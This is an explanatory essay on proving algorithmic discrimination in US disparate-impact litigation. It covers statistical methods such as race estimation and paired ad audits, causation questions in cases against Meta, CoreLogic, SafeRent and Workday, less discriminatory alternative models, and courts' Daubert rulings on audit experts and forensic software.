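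An auditor who tests enough subgroups will eventually find a disparity by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The plaintiffs' expert in *Karlo* had tested five age groups, so the company's expert argued for a threshold of 1%, at which the results were no longer significant. The Third Circuit said that omitting the correction may sometimes only reduce the weight of the findings rather than make them inadmissible, and told the trial judge to reconsider the testimony.

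The ruling leaves room for judgement about when to correct for multiple tests. A correction makes less sense for a plaintiff who claimed from the start that the layoffs hurt workers over 50 than for an analyst who searched for an age cutoff that showed a disparity. Algorithmic audits often resemble the second case, because auditors can easily use software to compare many combinations of race, sex, age and location. An auditor can limit the problem by writing down the main comparison before seeing the data and reporting every test afterwards.

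### Estimating race from surname and address

Many companies do not record race, and US lending rules generally forbid lenders to ask about it outside mortgages. Chien and colleagues name this missing information as one of five gaps where legal investigations need help from researchers. Auditors commonly fill it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

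probability of a race, given surname and place ∝ (share of people with that surname who are of that race) × (share of that race's population who live in that place)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the auditor scales the results to add up to 100%. For example, if 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans, the results are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The method therefore estimates a 67% chance that a person with that surname and address is Black. It assumes that, within each race, surnames are spread evenly across places.

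The auditor can then assign each person to their most likely group, or count this person as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. Either choice can bias the result. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, assigning people to groups makes the disparity look smaller. Suppose the method mislabels 150 of the large employer's Black applicants as white and 150 of its white applicants as Black. If the mislabelled people pass at their true groups' usual rates, the measured gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 5, and from 3.2 standard deviations to about 2.0.

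Errors related to the outcome can exaggerate the disparity instead. An auditor who keeps only people with a very high estimated chance of being Black will mostly keep residents of heavily Black neighbourhoods. If a lender treats everyone in those neighbourhoods badly, the audit will overstate the gap for Black borrowers in general. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2021) showed that data with estimated race can usually only place a disparity within a range. An expert who reports that range gives the other side less to challenge.

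Regulators have used estimates of race for years. In December 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used such estimates to accuse it of letting dealers charge minority borrowers more. Ally settled, so no court tested the estimates. The lending industry commissioned a study that criticised the method's accuracy, and in 2018 Congress revoked the bureau's guidance on this kind of lending but did not prohibit the method. Meta adopted a version of it for the advertising system it built under its settlement with the Justice Department.

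The clearest judicial approval of the method comes from voting law. In *Clerveaux v. East Ramapo Central School District* (2021), the Second Circuit upheld a ruling that relied on it to estimate how voters of different races voted in school board elections. The decision helps auditors because it shows that estimates of race can support a judgment after trial. But the case concerned voting patterns across a district, so a lender could still argue that the estimates are less reliable for its own customers.

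### The State Farm survey as statistical proof

The survey in Huskey's suit against State Farm avoided this problem by asking policyholders directly. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) gives enough detail to apply the two measures to the survey answers. The table assumes that all 648 white and 151 Black respondents answered every question, and states each outcome in its favourable form.

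| Outcome | White respondents | Black respondents | Impact ratio | Approximate standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer paid within a month | 39% | 30% | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Insurer asked for no extra material | 54% | 36% | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Claim took fewer contacts with staff | 51% | 42% | 0.82 | 2.0 |

The difference in requests for extra material is strong by either measure. The third result is weaker than the calculation suggests, because the complaint alleges only that chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. Rounding or missing answers could explain the discrepancy. The complaint also labels the two answer groups "one-to-three" contacts and "three or more", so it is unclear which group includes people with exactly three.

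The comparison group is a larger weakness, because the complaint gives no sign that the survey adjusted for the type or size of the damage. Either could affect how long a claim takes and how much paperwork it needs. The second plaintiff, Riian Wynn, offers a closer comparison. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off her townhouse and the three attached to it. A white neighbour, also insured by State Farm, filed a claim on the same day for similar damage. According to the complaint, Wynn's claim took about three months longer and needed dozens more contacts. One pair of neighbours cannot establish a pattern, but this one suggests that the disparities the survey found may not be due only to differences in damage.

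The 2023 ruling let the plaintiffs proceed under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers discriminatory terms and services connected with housing. Judge Kendall dismissed two other claims under the Act, one because State Farm had not made anyone's home "unavailable" and the other because the provision does not cover insurers.

The plaintiffs have since struggled to get better evidence than the survey. In February 2024, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois observed that "Plaintiff does not know if any of these tools actually exist", and that State Farm did not seem entirely sure either. He postponed discovery of class-wide claims data and statistics until the parties had identified the tools. Discovery was still unfinished in February 2026, and no court had decided whether State Farm's own records show the same disparities.

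### Whether algorithms give cleaner evidence

Kim and Eisler argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decisions it was designed for. Many legal scholars think software is too opaque for the existing law, but Kim and Eisler answer that human judgement is also opaque, and harder to test. Two managers may judge the same résumé differently, and one manager may judge it differently before and after lunch. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an auditor can run it on a group of people, separate the results by race and measure the gap. They call the result "the cleanest statistical evidence the law has ever seen".

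Algorithms may also make parts of a discrimination claim easier to prove besides the disparity itself. A plaintiff must identify a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court would not let about 1.5 million women sue as one class, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a federal judge in California described the company's applicant-screening software as a "unified policy" and in 2025 let a nationwide age-discrimination claim proceed as a group action. That was a preliminary decision about who could sue together, and the court had not found any disparity. An auditor can also rerun a model without one of its inputs to see whether the gap narrows, a test that isn't possible with a manager's decisions.

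This argument is persuasive for a fixed model that the auditor can run freely, but less so for systems built on large language models, which can give different answers to the same input. Kim and Eisler acknowledge this, although elsewhere they call algorithms' outputs "deterministic". They reply that the overall pattern stays stable even when single answers vary, and cite an experiment in which language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés and produced consistent racial and gender disparities. That is a good answer for proving a disparity between groups, but it helps less with an individual's claim, because a rejected applicant might have passed on a second run. The stability also depends on keeping the model, its instructions and its settings the same.

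Measured disparities can mislead when a company changes its model, a problem Kim and Eisler do not discuss. Suppose version 1 of a screening tool passes 80% of applicants of either race and version 2 passes 40%. If version 1 screened 800 white and 200 Black applicants, and version 2 screened 200 white and 800 Black applicants, the combined pass rates are 72% and 48%. The impact ratio is 0.67, yet neither version treated the groups differently. Combining versions can also hide a real disparity. An auditor therefore needs to know which version made each decision, and needs the company to have kept the old versions. Customers can also choose their own settings, as CrimSAFE's landlords did, so one product may contain many practices.

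Disputes over comparison groups also remain when an auditor can run the model. If the auditor tests a hiring tool on invented résumés, the employer can object that its real applicants differ. Kim and Eisler are right that software removes one source of noise, the inconsistency of human decision-makers, but the auditor still has to choose the right people to compare and find out their race.

Kim and Eisler accept that successful suits have been rare, and blame a lack of information. People often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and those who do know cannot see how it treated everyone else. The State Farm case supports this explanation. Kim and Eisler propose access for regulators, wider rights for testers, and a requirement that companies report the results of automated decisions by race and sex. Their model for the reporting is the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the composition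 of their workforces to the federal government. In July 2026, two months before their essay appeared, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form.

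## Whether the disparity comes from the system and from the defendant

A plaintiff who has measured a substantial disparity still has to show what caused it. The gap may come from the algorithm, or from differences that existed before anyone used it. Even if the algorithm is the cause, the plaintiff may have sued the wrong company, because several companies are often involved in one automated decision. A vendor builds the tool, a customer chooses its settings and an employee acts on the result.

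### Robust causality

The Supreme Court set out its "robust causality" requirement in *Inclusive Communities*. A Dallas non-profit accused Texas officials of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. But it added that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the plaintiff can point to a policy of the defendant's that caused it. The majority worried that developers and agencies would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. The non-profit lost when the case returned to the trial judge, who found that it had not tied the disparity to a specific policy.

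Appeals courts disagree about how much the requirement added, as the Second Circuit noted in its 2026 ruling on the tenant-screening company CoreLogic. The Ninth Circuit requires plaintiffs to show that the challenged policy, "and not some other factor or policy", caused the effect. The Fifth Circuit also reads the decision as setting a tougher test. The Second Circuit does not think the decision created a new rule, though it agrees that defendants are not liable for disparities they did not cause. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, an auditor has to rule out other explanations, and a controlled experiment is the most convincing way to do so.

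### Paired advertisements

Auditors of advertising systems can run something close to a controlled experiment. A platform may show an advertisement to more white users than Black users because more white users were online that day, or because other advertisers bid more for Black users' attention, rather than because of its algorithm. Auditors therefore run two advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Outside influences should affect both equally, so the auditors attribute any difference in who sees them to the platform. The test shows no bias if both advertisements reach an audience that is 60% Black, but if one audience is 60% Black and the other 50%, the platform has treated the two advertisements differently.

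Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied this design to Meta. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Critics accuse the for-profit colleges of targeting racial minorities and leaving students with debt and poor job prospects. They paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees and none was very selective. If Meta's algorithm had learned the historical pattern, it would show each for-profit college's advertisement to a larger share of Black users than the paired public college's.

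Meta tells advertisers the region, but not the race, of the people who saw an advertisement, so the researchers worked out race from region.

1. They took names and addresses from North Carolina's public voter file, which records race.
2. They built an audience of 15,000 Black voters from one group of regions and 15,000 white voters from another.
3. They ran both advertisements for 24 hours, with a budget of $50 each, and counted the people reached in each region. Anyone reached in a region where they had selected only Black voters counted as Black.
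4. They repeated the test with the regions swapped, so that a local difference could not pass for a racial one.

They then subtracted the Black share of the public college's audience from the Black share of the for-profit college's audience and applied the standard-deviation test to the difference.

| For-profit and public college | Black share of students | Result with plain advertisements | Result with realistic advertisements |
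|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 79% and 7% | Significant in both tests | Significant |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 29% and 2% | Significant in one of two tests | Significant |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 42% and 7% | Significant in both tests | Significant |

The plain advertisements showed a campus or a logo under the same headline. In all six tests of these advertisements, the for-profit college's reached a larger share of Black users. The realistic advertisements came from the colleges' own campaigns and showed a Black person for the for-profit college and a white person for the public one. They widened the gap, which for Strayer rose from 7 percentage points in one plain test to 11 in a realistic one. Further tests covered three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one, DeVry University's advertisement had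 an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The difference between the paired colleges was significant in two of these three tests.

The researchers tested for a gap in one direction only and counted anything above 1.64 standard deviations as significant, slightly below the two standard deviations that courts usually look for. The lower threshold hardly matters for the larger gaps, because at least 1,500 people saw each advertisement and even a 7-point gap therefore exceeds three standard deviations. The findings on the three main pairs also remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

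This is good evidence that Meta's system produced the disparity. It also largely settles who was responsible, because the researchers, as the advertisers, chose a balanced audience, and Meta alone decided who in that audience saw each advertisement.

Meta could still argue that the paired colleges differed in ways besides profit status, such as name recognition. It could also argue that Black users were more likely to click on the for-profit ads and that its algorithm responded to those clicks. In that case, the algorithm would still have caused the disparity, but Meta could try to justify it at the second step of the disparate-impact test by arguing that the ads were relevant to users. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's platform "racially discriminates". Their experiment shows a disparity, but whether it is unlawful also depends on Meta's justification and the available alternatives,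 which they could not test from outside the company.

### What the court made of the education study

The Equal Rights Center based its suit against Meta on this study, but the suit concerns users in the District of Columbia and the study tested voters in North Carolina. When the researchers repeated the experiment using whole states and included voters from Florida, the results varied more. The Center may therefore need a new test on District residents, or proof that Meta uses the same algorithm everywhere.

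No judge has yet considered these points. Judge Williams of the D.C. Superior Court let the case proceed in a July 2025 order that did not mention the study. She accepted the complaint's allegations as true and found that they connected a practice to a disparity, because the Center had alleged that Meta's delivery algorithm made Black users more likely to see certain advertisements. She did not discuss how anyone had measured this, so the order does not indicate how the study would fare at trial.

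Judge Williams did decide one relevant legal question, rejecting Meta's argument that Section 230 gave it immunity because other companies had written the advertisements. She reasoned that the alleged harm came from Meta's own steering, and that Meta did not gain immunity merely because it would have had nothing to steer without the advertisements. An audit that separates the platform's choices from the advertisers' therefore helps a plaintiff prove causation and answer this defence.

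She also allowed a second claim, that Meta had misled users by saying it matched advertisements to people by relevance when it was partly steering the advertisements by race. For that claim, the Center could use the study to contradict Meta's description of its service.

### The landlord's decision in CoreLogic

The plaintiffs in the CoreLogic case relied on more general statistics. In 2020 the trial judge held that national and Connecticut figures on racial differences in criminal records were enough to take the disparate-impact claims to trial. The Supreme Court had also accepted national figures in *Dothard*. But such figures do not measure how many people CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's product, flagged, or how many of them landlords rejected. Neither court in the CoreLogic case resolved whether the figures proved a disparity, because the case was decided on the question of who had caused the rejection.

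After the trial, the judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the company neither set rental terms nor denied anyone housing. The Second Circuit rejected that reasoning in 2026, holding that the Act excludes no class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable. But the plaintiff must show proximate cause, a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the injury. The harm must occur at "the first step" after the conduct, and it is not enough that the defendant could have foreseen it.

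The Second Circuit found that several decisions by WinnResidential, the landlord's manager, came between CoreLogic's software and Mikhail Arroyo's rejection. WinnResidential set the search criteria and the message that accompanied a match, and it decided whether to reject the applicant. The message on Mikhail's report told staff to "verify the applicability of these records" and follow their own screening policies.

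His mother, Carmen Arroyo, argued that the manager had in effect only passed on CoreLogic's decision. She relied on the "cat's paw" doctrine, under which an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. The facts partly supported her, since the leasing agent saw only that CrimSAFE had found a record and told her the application had failed. But CoreLogic's default setting gave every user the full record, and WinnResidential had hidden the details from on-site staff because its executives feared that leasing commissions would influence them.

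The court's reasoning is persuasive for a product that filters records by rules the landlord selects, but less so for a score that the vendor designs and customers seldom question. The Second Circuit reviewed the finding on causation only for clear error, so a trial judge with different facts could reach a different result. An auditor could supply some of those facts by measuring how often customers reject the tool's recommendations. If landlords followed its recommendations in 99 cases out of 100, it would be harder to argue that they exercised independent judgement.

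Plaintiffs also need to be careful about whom they sue. The court blamed decisions made by WinnResidential, which had already settled with Arroyo and was not a defendant.

### A score that the vendor designed

CoreLogic's screening business was later renamed SafeRent Solutions and faced a second suit over a different product. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Black and Hispanic applicants in Massachusetts challenged a score that rated applicants' risk as tenants. Mary Louis, the lead plaintiff, had a housing voucher, so a public agency would pay much of her rent. The plaintiffs alleged that the score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic voucher holders because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the vouchers.

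SafeRent argued, as it had in Connecticut, that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 the federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claim proceed. The plaintiffs had a better argument on causation than Arroyo did, because they alleged that SafeRent itself had decided what went into the score. A landlord can judge whether an old shoplifting charge matters, but can hardly reassess a score without knowing how the vendor calculated it.

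The parties settled, and the judge approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop scoring voucher holders unless an outside organisation had validated the score. It did not admit liability, and no court decided whether the score had caused the disparity. The Second Circuit's later decision does not bind courts in Massachusetts, but a vendor there would cite it.

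### Workday as the employers' agent

Job applicants can also argue that a vendor is covered as an employer's agent, because Title VII and the federal age and disability discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Derek Mobley relied on this definition when he sued Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had rejected him. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

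Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as an agent, because the complaint alleged that its customers had delegated to it a task employers traditionally perform, deciding which applicants to reject or advance. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, who takes no part in the decision when an employer uses the program to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40.

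She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and the employers that buy it do not know. Nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case unless the law treated the vendor as an agent.

By this test, CrimSAFE, as the Connecticut courts described it, is closer to the spreadsheet, and Workday's software, as Mobley described it, is closer to a recruiter. But the Connecticut courts had trial evidence, whereas Judge Lin was accepting Mobley's allegations as true. Workday may still prove that its customers make the decisions.

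Mobley had no audit showing that the software caused a disparity. Judge Lin inferred that it did from the number of rejections he received across many industries, with Workday as the common factor, and from their timing. Mobley had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Lin also cited his allegations about biased training data, research on similar systems, and a hiring algorithm that Amazon had abandoned after it disadvantaged women.

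The timing is good evidence that software rejected Mobley, but not that his race, age or disability played a part. A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because if every applicant had a 3% chance of success with each application, about one in twenty would fail a hundred times in a row. The inference may be enough for a complaint, but at trial Mobley will need to compare how the software treated different groups.

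In May 2025 Judge Lin let Derek Mobley invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. The group, called a collective, covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Workday objected that its tools' effects varied between employers. Judge Lin answered that whether the system had a disparate impact was "susceptible to common proof", however much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations (quoted in MLex, *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status*, 2025).

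Three more plaintiffs have since joined Mobley, and most of the 2026 rulings concern which claims they may add. In March Judge Lin dismissed some claims but let the plaintiffs try again. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

In her more important ruling, on 22 June, she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters in the state. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she also held Workday directly liable under that law for what it did on employers' behalf. The plaintiffs therefore need not first prove that each employer broke the law. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs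 had added it without permission.

The age claim, which began the group action, has a legal weakness because the federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

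On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to deny the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that the case involves three separate features, built by two companies and trained on different data, that each customer switches on and configures. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. Judge Lin will hear the dispute on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

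If Workday is right about its products, the plaintiffs' expert would have to go beyond comparing rejection rates across the whole platform and identify which feature scored each applicant, under which settings, and what the employer did with the score. The plaintiffs will have to do this without Workday's own bias-testing data, which a magistrate judge ruled privileged in May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

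### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

If the defendant justifies its system, the plaintiff must offer a less discriminatory alternative. With an algorithm, finding one can be a technical exercise, because two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. Suppose an employer could use either of two models to screen 1,000 white applicants, 550 of them qualified, and 1,000 Black applicants, 500 of them qualified.

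| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants who pass | 600 | 560 |
| Black applicants who pass | 450 | 490 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Qualified white applicants rejected | 75 | 95 |
| Qualified Black applicants rejected | 125 | 105 |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 200 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Model B passes as many people as model A with the same accuracy, and it satisfies the four-fifths rule. An employer using model A would struggle to explain why it needed that model instead of model B.

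To find a model like B, an analyst trains many versions of the system. Some leave out an input or combine the inputs differently, and others add a penalty for disparity to the goal the software optimises. The analyst then measures each version's accuracy and disparity on records not used in training. After hundreds of attempts, some versions will look fairer by luck, so the best one needs to be tested again on fresh records.

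The parties may also disagree about whether the alternative is accurate enough. With 2,000 test records, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by nearly two percentage points either way, so a model that scores 79% may be just as good. The online lender Upstart faced this problem after agreeing with civil rights groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model. The firm identified possible alternatives with smaller disparities, but the two sides could not agree by its final report in 2024 on how much lost accuracy would rule one out.

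The plaintiff generally has to find a less harmful alternative and, under Title VII, must also show that the employer refused to adopt it. This rule is awkward for algorithms because the employer or its vendor has the training data and can search for alternatives far more easily. A plaintiff may have to obtain the data through discovery, build a better model and offer it to the company before they can show a refusal. Even that would not be enough in an age case, because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful alternative existed. A better model might therefore be useful evidence for the age collective suing Workday, but it could not decide the claim.

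Companies have a reason to look for less discriminatory models before they are sued, but some worry that choosing a model for its racial results is itself discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. The Court distinguished this from considering fairness while designing an exam. A company therefore probably faces less legal risk if it compares models before using one than if it withdraws results people have already received.

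No court appears to have decided an algorithmic discrimination case by comparing the defendant's model with a proposed replacement, but courts have considered alternatives to simpler practices. When the Boston police officers' case returned to the First Circuit in 2016, the court held that a jury could find that the city had refused a workable alternative to relying on hair tests alone. The officers had proposed follow-up urine tests for anyone whose hair tested positive. That alternative was easy to describe, but a plaintiff challenging an algorithm may have to build a replacement model.

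The Equal Rights Center may be able to avoid that work because Meta already runs a possible alternative. Under its settlement with the Justice Department, Meta built a system that adjusts its bidding for housing advertisements when the racial or gender mix of the people seeing them differs too much from a benchmark. Imana and colleagues note that Meta later extended the system to employment and credit advertisements but not to education. The Center could propose extending it to college advertisements, and Meta would probably have to argue that it works less well there or costs advertisers too much.

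## When courts admit or exclude the auditor's testimony

A disparate-impact case tends to end if the judge excludes the auditor's testimony as unreliable, because plaintiffs seldom have other evidence of the disparity. Two EEOC cases over the screening of job applicants ended this way, and both relied on the same expert.

### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Under Rule 702, a qualified expert may testify if four conditions hold.

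1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or a judge sitting alone, to understand the evidence or decide a fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An amendment that took effect in December 2023 clarified that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four conditions. The drafting committee explained that many judges had wrongly treated the second and fourth conditions as questions of weight and left them to the jury. This matters to auditors because their opponents often attack the data or the way the auditor applied a standard test. A judge today may have to resolve an objection like the one in *Karlo*, that the expert had not corrected for multiple tests, before admitting the findings.

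Judges usually start with the factors that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) when deciding whether a method is reliable. They don't have to use every factor, and appeals courts normally overturn their decisions only for an abuse of discretion. An auditor could address the factors as follows.

| *Daubert* factor | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
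| Has anyone tested the method? | The auditor ran it once, on the defendant's system | The auditor also ran it on systems whose bias was already known |
| Has it had peer review? | The auditor invented it for the lawsuit | Other researchers reviewed and published it before the lawsuit |
| What is its error rate, and what standards control its use? | The auditor reports only statistical significance | The auditor also measures labelling errors and follows rules written in advance |
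| Do specialists accept it? | It uses a new measure of bias | It uses matched pairs, regression or the standard-deviation test |

The error rate is usually the hardest to supply. A 5% significance level limits false alarms due to chance, but it does not account for errors from wrong race labels, missing records or test accounts that behave unlike real users. To measure those errors as well, an auditor could build 200 simulated screening tools, half with a deliberate penalty for one group, and audit them all. If the audit flagged 94 of the biased tools and 4 of the neutral ones, its false-alarm rate would be 4% and it would miss 6% of the biased tools. For an advertising audit, a simpler check is to run two identical advertisements and confirm that no gap appears between them.

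### Race judged from photographs

Kaplan, a for-profit education company, began checking some applicants' credit after it found that financial-aid officers had stolen students' money. The EEOC sued, alleging that the checks screened out more Black applicants than white ones. Its only evidence of a disparity came from Kevin Murphy, an industrial psychologist. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, upheld the exclusion of his work in *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corporation* (Kethledge, 2014).

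Murphy had credit results for 4,670 applicants but no record of their race. The EEOC subpoenaed driving-licence records. Eleven states supplied applicants' race, and 36 states and the District of Columbia supplied colour photographs of about 900 people. Five raters sorted each photograph into one of five racial categories, and Murphy accepted a label if four of them agreed. Fewer than four agreed on 11.7% of the photographs.

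The raters had no written criteria and no experience of identifying race by sight. Murphy had also given them the applicants' names, which could have influenced them. When he checked their labels, they matched licence records for 95.7% of 47 people and Kaplan's personnel records for 80% of another 10. Murphy conceded that 57 comparisons could not establish that the method was reliable. Nobody had peer-reviewed the method, and the EEOC's own guidance discouraged employers from identifying race visually. Kethledge called the method "homemade", "tested by no one, and accepted only by the witness himself".

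The sample was a separate reason to exclude the testimony. Murphy's final group contained 1,090 applicants, of whom 23.8% had failed the credit check, compared with 13.3% of all 4,670 applicants. A sample that overrepresents failures can show a racial disparity where none exists. Suppose 130 of 1,000 Black applicants and 130 of 1,000 white applicants fail. If the auditor obtains records for 100 of the Black applicants who failed, 50 of the white applicants who failed and 300 people of each race who passed, the failure rates appear to be 25% for Black applicants and 14% for white applicants.

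Murphy could have avoided most of these problems. A sound audit would have hidden the names from the raters, given them written criteria and first tested them on several hundred photographs of people whose race was on record. With a measured error rate, the EEOC could have argued that random mislabelling usually makes a gap look smaller. Murphy also needed to draw a random sample or adjust the sample so that its failure rate matched the full group's.

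### A database full of errors

Freeman, which organises trade shows and conventions, checked applicants' criminal records and, for jobs involving money, their credit. The EEOC sued in 2009. Murphy's figures looked like strong evidence of a racial disparity. According to the EEOC's *Opening Brief of Plaintiff-Appellant*, 30 of 127 Black applicants (23.6%) had failed the credit check, compared with 29 of 695 white applicants (4.2%). By the standard-deviation test, that gap is nearly eight standard deviations.

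In *EEOC v. Freeman* (2013), Freeman's lawyers compared Murphy's database with the records the company had handed over. Judge Titus then excluded Murphy's reports for faults that included the following:

| Fault | What a sound audit would have done |
|---|---|
| Murphy had files on 58,892 applicants but analysed fewer than 2,014, nearly all from two spreadsheets | Analyse every background check in the relevant period, or a random sample |
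| The claims ran into 2011 and 2012, but he included only 19 people from after mid-October 2008, and listed all but one as failing | Cover the whole period in the same way |
| More than 30% of the credit failures dated from before July 2006, when Freeman had a stricter policy | Remove results from the old policy |
| He had no data from about half of Freeman's branches | Add them, or show that they resembled the others |
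| Of 41 people for whom the EEOC sought back pay, 29 were missing or had an error in their entry | Check entries against the original records before calculating anything |

The ruling also covered a supplementary report by Murphy, which the EEOC had filed in January 2013 to oppose Freeman's motion to exclude his work. Murphy had supposedly corrected the errors and still found a disparity. But the new analysis kept the results from the old credit policy and counted 13 people twice, 11 of whom had failed. Titus also held that the report was filed too late.

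The EEOC fell back on national statistics about credit and criminal records. Titus rejected them because the general population might differ from Freeman's applicants. For example, the national figures showed a large gap between white and Hispanic people, but the EEOC's experts had found no significant gap between those groups at Freeman. The judge in the CoreLogic case was more receptive to national figures, but a plaintiff who has the company's own records can expect a court to ask for an analysis of those records.

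Without the expert, the EEOC lost on summary judgment, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed in *EEOC v. Freeman* (2015). Judge Gregory's opinion for the court affirmed only because the exclusion was justified and expressed no view on whether Freeman had discriminated. Judge Agee wrote separately to rebuke the EEOC for continuing to use an expert whose work other courts had rejected. Later that year the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, compared the agency to an "unwise gambler" who would not fold and ordered it to pay Freeman's reasonable attorneys' fees (*EEOC v. Freeman*, 2015).

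The size of the gap Murphy found does not make up for the flaws in his analysis. Random typing errors would be unlikely to create a gap of eight standard deviations, but nobody could tell how much his choice of records had contributed to it.

### DNA software that passed

Seven years after *Kaplan*, the Sixth Circuit considered evidence from software in a criminal case. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to the roommate of Daniel Gissantaner, whose felony conviction barred him from possessing a gun. The pistol carried DNA from three people, a mixture too complex for an analyst to interpret reliably by eye. The police laboratory used the program STRmix, which calculates how much more likely the mixture would be if a particular person had contributed to it than if that person had not. The result for Gissantaner was 49 million, although the contributor he matched had left only eight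 or nine cells.

The trial judge appointed two experts. Both considered STRmix reliable in general, but one thought it unreliable in this case, and the judge excluded the result. Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020) explains that the judge was mainly concerned that the laboratory had not properly validated the program on samples as complex as this one.

The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Judge Sutton (2021) applied the *Daubert* factors. Scientists can test STRmix by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the program identifies them. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it, although only two studies were clearly by people unconnected with its development. In one study, the program excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture, and most of its mistakes came with low ratios. Forensic laboratories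 had written guidelines for such software, and more than 45 of them used STRmix.

The Third Circuit followed this reasoning for a rival program, TrueAllele. Judge Bove (2026), in *United States v. Anderson*, cited 42 validation studies and a false-positive rate of 0.005% from a study that the government's expert had helped conduct. The company had also run five other programs on the same DNA and obtained similar results. The court held that the defence did not need the source code to test the program. Although the court ruled after the 2023 amendment and required the government to prove reliability, it left the program's alleged flaws to cross-examination.

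### Whether courts are stricter with audits than with software

There is some evidence that courts scrutinize auditors' methods more strictly than software. The Sixth Circuit expected Murphy to have tested his method and noted that nobody had peer-reviewed it. In *Gissantaner*, however, the same court said disputes about the adequacy of testing were generally for cross-examination, and it accepted studies by the software's developers. In *United States v. Sterlingov* (2024), a money-laundering case, a federal judge admitted the output of proprietary cryptocurrency-tracing software even though nobody had compiled an error rate for it, according to MagLaw's *AI Takes the Stand* (2026).

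A court may also never examine whether a screening system works. Kaplan never had to prove that its credit checks identified dishonest applicants, because the EEOC's case failed at the first step of the disparate-impact test, where the EEOC had to validate its method for measuring the checks' effect.

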